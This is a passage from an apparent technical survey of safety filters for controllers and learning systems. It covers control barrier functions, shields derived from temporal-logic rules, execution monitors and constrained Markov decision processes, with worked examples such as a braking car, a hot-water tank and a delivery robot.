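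After *k* steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)*ᵏ* times its starting value, so it is never negative. With γ = 1, the rule only requires the next state to be in the set. If that set is also the whole safe set, the rule permits exactly the actions in *A*(*s*), as defined in the first section.

Real controllers also act in steps, even on systems that change continuously, because a computer picks an action and holds it until the next update. The continuous condition does not cover the time between updates. Suppose the filter for the car uses α = 2 but updates only once a second. At 51 m and 20 m/s, *h* is 11 and the limit on acceleration is −5 + 5 · 2 · 11/20 = +0.5 m/s², so the filter cuts the driver's request from 1 to 0.5. One second later the car is 30.75 m from the wall at 20.5 m/s and needs 42 m to stop. The condition for steps, even with γ = 1, would have required braking at 2.1 m/s² or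 more.

At 200 updates a second the gap shrinks to 5 milliseconds, and a small extra margin can cover it. The step version can be harder to compute, though, because the search for the nearest permitted action may no longer be a quadratic program. For the car, $h(F(s,a))$ contains the square of the action, and in general it can be any function of *a*.

### How one check can cover all future time

The filter does one calculation using only the car's present distance and speed, then passes or replaces one action. This keeps the car clear of the wall for all time because *h* already includes a prediction. Its term *v*²/(2*b*) is how far the car will travel if it brakes fully from now on.

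The check fails if *h* contains no such prediction. If *h* is just the distance *d*, the same condition becomes −*v* ≥ −α*d*, which doesn't include the action, so at any moment the check permits either every action or none. At 60 m and 20 m/s with α = 0.5, the condition is 20 ≤ 30, which holds whatever the driver does, so the filter would allow full throttle. Shortly afterwards the speed exceeds half the distance, and no braking can restore the inequality at that moment.

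The brakes affect distance only through speed, which control theorists call "relative degree two". In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe a standard fix called the exponential control barrier function, which applies the condition twice. For the car with both constants at 0.5, it keeps *v* ≤ 0.5*d* and requires braking of at least *v* − 0.25*d*. This formula includes the braking action but doesn't account for the limit of the brakes. At 100 m and 40 m/s, the car satisfies *v* ≤ 0.5*d*, but the rule requires braking at 15 m/s² and the brakes can deliver only 5. The car needs 160 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time. In their 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues warn that a similar construction of theirs may fail when actions have limits, and they describe how to design barrier functions for that case as an open question.

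### Where a valid *h* comes from when actuators have limits

The quadratic program has no solution when no allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. Zeng (2022), in *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions*, treats this as a central problem of the method. A function *h* that satisfies the condition only with unlimited braking force is not a valid barrier function, even if its formula looks reasonable.

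One way to respect the limits from the start is to choose an emergency manoeuvre (a fallback policy) that the actuators can perform, and to define *h*(*s*) as the smallest margin that would occur if the system carried out that manoeuvre from *s* onwards. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops, which gives *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Ames and colleagues state in the 2019 survey that, under some smoothness conditions, this method always yields a valid control barrier function, and that the manoeuvre is a permitted action everywhere in the resulting set. The set may be much smaller than the largest safe set, because swerving might succeed where braking fails. Ames and colleagues' barrier function for keeping a car in its lane has the same structure as the one for the wall. It is the distance to the edge of the lane minus the sideways speed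 squared over twice the greatest sideways acceleration.

With this recipe, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre if there is no formula for the outcome. It also needs the gradient of the result, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (Freire and Nicotra, 2024) draws instead on reference governors, which adjust the target given to a controller so that the system stays within its limits. It shows how to turn the margins used there into barrier functions for limits on both states and actions. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) computes *h* by optimising the system's behaviour over a limited horizon. That method assumes that the designer already knows at least part of some controlled invariant set, so it can only enlarge a known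 safe region.

### When the model is wrong

All of the arithmetic so far trusts the number *b*. Suppose the filter uses 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 4. A car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s has *h* = 0 and counts as safe. The filter orders full braking, which is the right order, and the car reaches the wall with a squared speed of

$$20^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 40 = 80,$$

or about 9 m/s. The filter evaluated its condition correctly throughout. The error was in *h*, which predicted the stopping distance of a different car.

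A cautious α can hide an error of this size in a test run. The car in the table never braked harder than 3.9 m/s², so it would have stopped in time even with the worn brakes. With α = 2 and the same start, the filter brakes later and soon commands more than 4 m/s², and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The safety proof, which is the same for both filters, holds for neither when *b* is wrong.

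Some modelling errors are harmless. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”*, deliberately leave air resistance out of their cruise-control model because drag only helps the car brake. Ames and colleagues also emphasise that the condition corrects small disturbances. If noise pushes the system just outside the set, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the system back. But this correction needs spare capacity. For the car at 20 m/s with *h* = −1, the condition requires braking at 5.125 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide. A system can recover only if the designer chose a set smaller than the largest safe set and left room around it.

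### Robust barrier functions

Robust versions make that room explicit. Garg and colleagues consider an unknown disturbance of size at most *δ* in the dynamics and let *l* be the steepest slope of *h*. The disturbance can then lower *h* at a rate of at most *lδ*, so they require

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+g\,a) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h) + l\delta .$$

If the state estimate may be off by *ε*, the controller must also keep the estimated *h* at or above *lε*. For the car, it is simpler to build the worst case into *h*. If the brakes may be as weak as 4 m/s², the edge of the safe set at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 50 m. If the distance reading may also be 2 m too high and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the edge moves to 20.5²/8 + 2, or about 54.5 m. Each uncertainty shrinks the set of states in which the car may operate, and the guarantee still depends on the actual errors staying within the assumed bounds.

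Some methods weaken the guarantee instead of shrinking the set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) allows disturbances in the action and guarantees that the system stays in a somewhat larger set. For random disturbances, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failed state. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) lets the condition vary over time and applies this to cruise control with changing road conditions and noisy dynamics.

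### Learned barrier functions: what has a proof

A neural network can serve as the controller, the filter or *h* itself, and each use needs a different proof. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) uses a network as the filter, correcting a car's steering so that the car stays outside a circle around an obstacle. Its *h* is a formula that depends on distance and heading. With the settings in the paper's illustration, the car may be as close as 4 m to the obstacle's centre when pointing directly away from it, but must stay at least about 7.7 m away when pointing straight at it. One algorithm verifies that a permitted steering angle exists for every heading, and a second builds the network so that its output always lies in the permitted range.

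The proof covers any sufficiently smooth controller, including a trained neural network, because the filter checks only the action the controller proposes. But the proof assumes the "kinematic bicycle model", which describes a car by its geometry and lets the steering angle change instantly. Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter on cars in the driving simulator CARLA, which do not follow that model exactly, and it reduced collisions with pedestrians by 99.4% to 100%. That is a very good result, but it is evidence from a test rather than a proof. If the proof had covered the simulated cars, no car that started in a safe state could have collided.

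In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe physical experiments with two machines. A small wheeled robot followed another robot and kept to its lane, and both barrier functions stayed non-negative. A rebuilt Segway, with motors limited to 15 volts in either direction, had a filter meant to keep it within 15 degrees of upright. Here too, the theorems apply to the equations for the machines, and the experiments show that the equations were close enough on the occasions tested.

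When a network supplies *h*, the barrier condition itself is in doubt, since a network that meets it at a million sampled states can violate it between them. The statistical certificate that Feng and colleagues obtained for a drone, described in the previous section, leaves the same gap. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* offers a mathematical analysis of its *h* under the stated assumptions, and tests the method in simulation. (Some researchers also fit barrier functions to the activations inside a language model, which raises the question of what its state is.)

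The filter, by contrast, has become routine. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, the documentation for the 2026b release of its control software, describes a built-in feature that solves the quadratic program at each step and applies the closest safe action. The solver can find that action in well under a hundredth of a second, but proving that the action is safe still requires a valid *h* and a model that matches the machine.

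## Shields: blocking actions that break a temporal rule

A barrier function needs a quantity that shrinks as danger approaches, such as the distance left after braking. Some rules have no such quantity because they concern the order and timing of events, such as "Once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds." A **shield** is a safety filter for these rules. Engineers compute it from a formal statement of the rule and a finite model of the environment. Parts of the theory already existed in control engineering and computer security.

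### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

A production line can be described as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting, finishing a part or breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham asked in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) when a controller can keep such a process within a given set of event sequences. Their controller, called a "supervisor", can only disable events. It can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down, so they divided events into controllable and uncontrollable ones.

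Let *L* be the set of sequences that can physically occur, *K* the non-empty subset of them that the designer accepts, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Suppose that every beginning of an accepted sequence is also in *K*. Then a supervisor can confine the process to exactly *K* if and only if

$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K .$$

If an uncontrollable event can follow an accepted sequence, the longer sequence must be accepted too. This is controlled invariance again, with sequences instead of states. If *K* doesn't meet this condition, it still has a largest subset that does, and the supervisor that enforces this subset disables as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham find the subset by repeated elimination, much as in the rowing-boat example.

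Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. In the solution, as soon as one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in. If the cat is out, it may roam the rest of the maze, but the mouse may use only the three rooms from which it can return.

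### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security starts from a device weaker than a shield, a monitor that watches a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The main result of Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

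A monitor has access to only one run of the program, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor can't allow a bad beginning that later steps would correct, because the program might stop before reaching them. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions give the definition of a safety property from the first section. A monitor therefore can't enforce "Nobody is denied the printer forever", since every finite wait could still end.

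One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the second state, it halts the program at any attempt to send. Defining "send" is difficult because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition has to include them all.

These monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but halting the program doesn't enforce it, because time keeps passing. Halting does work if the rule counts program steps instead of seconds. Physical systems have the same problem, since switching off a car's controller does not stop the car.

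A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the liveness property that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. It withholds every action while the program continues as if each had taken effect, then releases them all once the program writes the record. If the program never writes one, none of its actions takes effect.

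The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. They do not include the rule that a program eventually closes whatever it opens, because a program may always open the next file before it closes the last, and then the monitor can never release the batch. Some actions also cannot be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an e-mail until it has seen what the program does with the reply.

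### From a rule to a shield

None of these monitors uses a model of what the outside world will do next. In 2015 Bloem and colleagues proposed computing a component, called a shield, that attaches to a system and enforces safety properties while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some errors are unacceptable even during learning, so the shield is meant to prevent them from the first trial onwards.

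The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner should save energy while following these rules, although nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

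Linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express the rules exactly. *G* means "at every step" and *X* means "one step later":

$$G(0 < \text{level} < 100)$$

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

The second formula covers closing: if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it is also closed for the two seconds after that. A mirror-image formula covers opening. A computer then builds the shield from the formulas and a description of the tank:

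1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the level and the valve setting each second and enters an error state at the end of a bad prefix. For the tank, this machine has to remember the valve's setting and how many more seconds the setting must last.
2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the **abstraction**. It must allow for everything the real environment can do, but it may be coarse. Here it says that the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with the valve closed.
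3. Combine the two into a game. In each round, one player, standing for the environment, picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the other player picks an action. The second player loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches its error state.
4. Solve the game by the elimination described for invariant sets. What remains is the **winning region** *W*, the states from which the second player can avoid losing forever.
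5. In each state, permit exactly the actions that lead to a state in *W*.

The tank's game has 602 states, and the computer needs less than a second to produce the shield.

We can do the elimination by hand for a nearly full tank. We count in whole litres, with 99 as the highest permitted level, and assume the worst case, in which the level rises by 2 litres every second the valve is open. Round 1 deletes 98 and 99 for a valve that must stay open for at least one more second, because the level could reach 100 or more. Round 2 also deletes 96 and 97 for a valve that must stay open for two more seconds, because the level could reach 98 or 99 with one second to go. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks opening it at 94 litres or above. By the same reasoning, it blocks closing the valve below 4 litres.

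When the valve is free to switch, the shield permits these settings for the next second:

| Valve now | Water level (litres) | Permitted setting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | either |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | either |
| Open | 98 or 99 | closed |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits of 4 and 93 litres. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, and the tank can't overflow for another three seconds. But by the time the level is too high, the timing rule forbids closing the valve, so checking the level and the timing separately would miss the danger.

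Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds on every trajectory as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far, the rule might then be broken whatever the learner did afterwards. The shield can therefore block an action that is harmless in a particular environment, such as opening the valve at 94 litres on a tank whose outflow never drops below half a litre per second.

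If the abstraction is wrong and the environment does something it excludes, the second player counts as having won. For example, a pipe might burst and the level fall by 5 litres in one second. The game then moves to a state from which that player cannot lose, so the shield, taken literally, permits every action from then on. An engineer would presumably want an alarm or a shutdown at that point and would have to add it separately.

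### Offering safe actions or correcting the choice

A "preemptive" shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from at each step. A "post-posed" shield checks the action the learner has chosen and, if it is not permitted, replaces it with one that is. A post-posed shield can also be added to a finished controller without retraining it, because the controller needs no information about the shield.

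The barrier-function filter of the previous section selects the safe action nearest to the proposed one, whereas the basic shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit several ranked actions. The shield selects the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes a different one only if all the submitted actions are unsafe.

After the shield corrects an action, the learning algorithm must assign a reward to the action that the learner proposed but did not carry out. It can assign a penalty, which discourages such proposals, or the reward that the substitute action earned. With the second method, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, which does no harm while the shield is in place. A penalty makes unsafe proposals rarer but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay after training with either method.

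Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. The proof may not apply once a shield is added, because the shield's response depends on its own memory. At 50 litres with the valve open, the action "close" closes the valve if it has been open for three seconds. If the valve opened a second ago, the shield replaces the action and the valve stays open. A learner that observes only the water level and the valve's setting sees the same action have different effects in what looks like the same state.

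Alshiekh and colleagues restore the convergence proof by treating the environment and the shield as one larger Markov decision process, in which the learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits. The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the rule needs no memory, as is often true of rules such as "never touch a wall". If a post-posed shield picks substitute actions at random, the probabilities may depend on the current states and on the learner's ranking of actions, but they must not change over time. The argument does not apply to learners that had no convergence proof without a shield, which include most of those that use deep neural networks.

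### The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in four simulated settings. In the first, a robot moved around a grid and had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On a 9 × 9 grid, it was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the robots without shields were ever penalised for breaking a rule.

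How the learner handled corrections also affected its performance. On the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and recorded no punishment for corrected ones found the best path. Robots that proposed one action at a time, or that recorded punishments, settled on a worse path. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never matched the shielded robot's score.

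In the second setting, a neural network learned to drive a car clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The third setting was the Atari game *Seaquest*, with two rules for the player's submarine. It had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. The learner worked from the screen image alone, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. In the water tank, two learning algorithms reached the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with it.

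The absence of violations follows from the proof if the abstraction is right, and in a simulated grid the abstraction can be exact. The faster learning is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. Alshiekh and colleagues see the main drawback as the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and they argue that no method can avoid this need if an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

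### Shields for random and partly hidden environments

Planning for the worst case can be wasteful when the worst case is rare. Opening the valve at 94 litres makes the tank overflow only if the level rises by the full 2 litres in each of the next three seconds. If a rise of this size has a 10% chance each second, independently of the other seconds, the risk of an overflow is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the probability of a later failure stays below some limit, assuming the safest available actions follow. With a limit of 1%, it would permit opening the valve at 94 litres.

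Such a shield no longer enforces the rule, and small risks add up. A controller that opened the valve at 94 litres every ten minutes would have about a 13% chance of at least one overflow a day. The shield also requires the probability of each outcome, while a worst-case shield requires only a list of possible outcomes. Research on these shields includes *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) and *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which relies on a known random model of the environment.

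When a model is too complicated for an exact calculation, a shield can simulate many possible futures and count the failures. This becomes expensive if the permitted risk is small. If the true probability of failure is above ε, the chance that *K* simulated futures all succeed is below (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep that chance below δ, the shield needs about

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

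simulations. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 1%, this comes to about 460,000 simulations for each action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, take a very similar formula from earlier work and give the answer as 46,000, apparently a slip by a factor of ten. Even the lower figure would be too slow, in their view.

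A shield may also have to work without full information about the state. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 2 litres in either direction, the shield can permit opening the valve only at readings of 91 litres or less, which is a small restriction. But suppose the gauge fails altogether while the valve is closed, and the level could be anything from 1 to 99 litres. All these levels are in the winning region, but the valve has to open at 1 litre and stay closed at 99, so no single action is safe for all of them.

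The elimination must therefore run on sets of states that fit the observations so far. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets for *n* states, which is more than 10²⁹ for the tank's 99 levels alone. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) study this setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes).

### A shield that learns the dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli start without a full model and learn the dynamics while the learner explores. They use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a margin of error, which is wide where data are scarce. The fallback policy is a simple linear controller with an invariant set inside the constraint set.

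When the learner proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The shield uses formulas instead of simulated futures, so a stricter limit on risk takes no extra computing time.

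The guarantee comes from adding up the risk of error at each step. If each check has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, a run of 1,000 steps is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − 1,000 · 10⁻⁴, or 90%. This assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set, its dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, the learned margins of error are accurate, and the predictions stay approximately Gaussian. The fallback policy and its invariant set must also be computed before learning starts, which requires some model of the system, at least near an equilibrium, so the dynamics are only partly unknown.

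Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. At the end of training, they measured no violations on any task. Early in training there were some, because the model did not yet have enough data for accurate margins of error. That is a real weakness, since the early trials are when a learner most needs a shield. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the theorem promised a safe run with probability 98%, and the measured rate was 100%. (Their table of results gives the permitted risk as 10⁻⁵ per step, but 98% over 200 steps corresponds to 10⁻⁴.)

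Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method earned the highest reward among the methods with perfect safety on seven of the ten tasks. Two of the seven are ties, and on one of the obstacle courses the lead was 0.4 points with standard errors of about 6. But the comparison favoured the rival shields, which had an exact model of the dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances.

Shielding greatly lowered scores on some tasks. When the cart had to reach a target speed while balancing the pole, the shielded learner scored about 31 points. Two methods that only limit the expected amount of harm scored 152 and 171, with safety rates of 98% and 81% respectively.

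The largest system was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, meant to hop forward without falling. With the shield it never fell in the final tests, and it earned 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. But the shield intervened at every step, so the fallback policy, not the learned one, controlled the robot throughout. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the fallback policy and the size of its invariant set, and that verifying a large enough set for a machine like this remains an open problem.

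## Constrained decision processes: safety as a limit on expected cost

Barrier functions and shields are meant to prevent every violation, which requires a model of the system. A designer who has no such model, or who can tolerate a little harm, may accept a weaker guarantee. In a **constrained Markov decision process** (constrained MDP), the controller should maximize its reward while keeping the average harm it causes below a limit.

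### Reward, cost and a limit

At each step, a constrained MDP has a cost *c*, which measures harm, as well as the reward *r* of an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The designer chooses the limit *d*. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, and the standard reference for it is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

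Suppose a delivery robot chooses a route every morning. The road earns 6 and is harmless. A shortcut through a busy yard earns 10 but has a 2% chance of a collision, which costs 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted number of days is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always taking the road earns 60 at no cost, and always taking the shortcut earns 100 at an expected cost of 0.2. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the robot cannot take the shortcut every day, but taking only the road leaves all of the permitted cost unused.

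### Solving it as a linear program

With finitely many states and actions and known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. The trick is to search over how often the controller does each thing, instead of over policies. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. These numbers are called the **occupancy measure**. Reward and cost are both linear in them:

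$$\max_{x\ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d .$$

The numbers must also be consistent with the dynamics. The controller can be in a state *s*′ only if it started there, with probability μ(*s*′), or arrived from somewhere else:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

Dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by its sum over all actions gives the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) prove in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* that, under some technical conditions, the linear program and the original problem have the same optimal value, even when costs are not discounted.

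The robot has only one state, so the consistency condition just makes the two numbers add up to 10. The cost limit is 0.02 · *x*(shortcut) ≤ 0.1, so *x*(shortcut) can be at most 5. The best policy splits the days evenly by tossing a fair coin each morning, and it earns 80. No policy that takes the same route every day can earn more than 60 within the limit. (A robot with a memory could do nearly as well without a coin. If it alternates routes, starting with the road, it earns 78.9.)

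In an ordinary Markov decision process there is no need to randomise, because some single action in each state is at least as good as any mixture. With a cost limit, the policy may have to randomise, but in at most one state. A linear program with a solution has one at a corner of the permitted region, where at most as many of the *x*(*s*, *a*) are positive as there are constraints, and here there is one constraint for each state and one for the cost limit. Every state that the controller visits has at least one positive *x*(*s*, *a*), so at most one state can have a second. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that with *M* limits, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has a similar result for long-run averages.

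### Putting a price on harm

For a robot with a neural network and a camera, the linear program would be far too large. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and to adjust the size of that penalty, the Lagrange multiplier λ, during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine in advance and may find that the car still earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

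Write $J_R$ for the expected discounted reward and $J_C$ for the expected discounted cost. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on the combined objective

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and then it changes the price in proportion to the excess cost, with a step size η:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

In the delivery robot example, λ starts at 0 and η = 100. The shortcut is better at first, and its cost is 0.1 over the limit, so λ rises by 10 at each update. At λ = 200, the expected penalty for a trip through the yard is 200 · 0.02 = 4, which equals the shortcut's extra reward over the road. Above λ = 200, the robot always takes the road and λ falls again.

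Altman showed that, under suitable conditions, this approach and the linear program have the same optimal value. Here both give 80. But when the Lagrange multiplier is 200, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the correct multiplier alone does not determine the coin toss. If the robot fully re-optimises its route after each update to the multiplier, it will switch between a route that exceeds the cost limit and one that has no cost.

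### What an average permits

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, and a policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a cost of 100 in each run and otherwise causes none. Its expected cost is 100/1,000 = 0.1, so it meets the limit. If a cost of 100 stands for a death, this limit permits an average of one death per thousand runs. Forward invariance would exclude this policy because some of its trajectories leave the constraint set.

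Discounting weakens the requirement further. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 100 that is certain to occur 66 days from now counts as 100 · 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.096. So a policy that is safe for two months and then always causes a disaster also meets the limit.

Barrier functions and shields require a safe action in every state of the safe set, however rarely the system gets there. An expected cost gives little weight to rare states. If the robot's brakes fail once in 10,000 runs and it then hits a pedestrian when it could have steered into a hedge, the collision's cost of 100 adds only 0.01 to the expected cost.

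The gap closes if *d* = 0 and costs are never negative. An expected cost of zero then means that a run with positive cost has probability zero. But learning algorithms work from trial runs, and no number of them can show that an expected cost is exactly zero.

### Chance constraints, risk measures and budgets

Other constraints depend on more than the average cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, lists several. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost reaches some level. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Another constraint limits the expected cost of the next action separately in each state, so rare states count as much as common ones. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to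 stay within a budget with probability one.

Here are three policies with the same expected cost of 0.1:

| Total cost of a run | Chance that it is 1 or more | CVaR, worst 1% | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in one run out of 10, otherwise 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in one run out of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

A chance constraint that allows costs of 1 or more with probability at most 1% rejects the second policy but passes the third, because it ignores how large those costs are. A CVaR limit of 5 passes the second and rejects the third, as does an almost-sure budget of 1. Some training algorithms, such as *TRC* (2023), use CVaR as the constraint.

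To enforce an almost-sure constraint, it helps to make the remaining budget part of the state. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapt this method from work by Sootla and colleagues published in 2022. The remaining budget *z* starts at *d* and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The remaining budget is divided by γ because later costs count for less, so the same amount can cover more of them. With a budget of 1 and γ = 0.9, a cost of 0.1 today leaves a budget of (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1 for tomorrow.

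"The budget never drops below zero" is a safety property, and the elimination procedure for invariant sets applies once the state includes the remaining budget. Costs must not be negative, because a negative cost at a later step could bring an overspent budget back above zero. The running total of bank transfers in the first section works the same way, allowing a rule about a whole day to be checked one command at a time.

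This guarantee is much stricter than a limit on the average cost. With an almost-sure budget of 0.1, the delivery robot can't use the shortcut for the first 22 days, because the discounted cost of a collision would exceed the budget. After that, the discounted cost is below 0.1, so the robot may risk one collision. If every available action carries some risk of a cost above the budget, no policy meets an almost-sure constraint.

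### Keeping to the limit during training

Methods that adjust a penalty on cost are designed to produce an acceptable policy by the end of training. Before then, the learner may exceed the limit by a lot, which matters if it is a real robot. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. CPO must choose each new policy before trying it, so it estimates the new policy's cost from runs of the old one. This estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so CPO considers only policies within an average distance δ of the old one, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit.

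Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing. The working algorithm also approximates the update it is supposed to make. When those errors leave it with no nearby policy that seems to meet the limit, it ignores reward for one update and only reduces cost.

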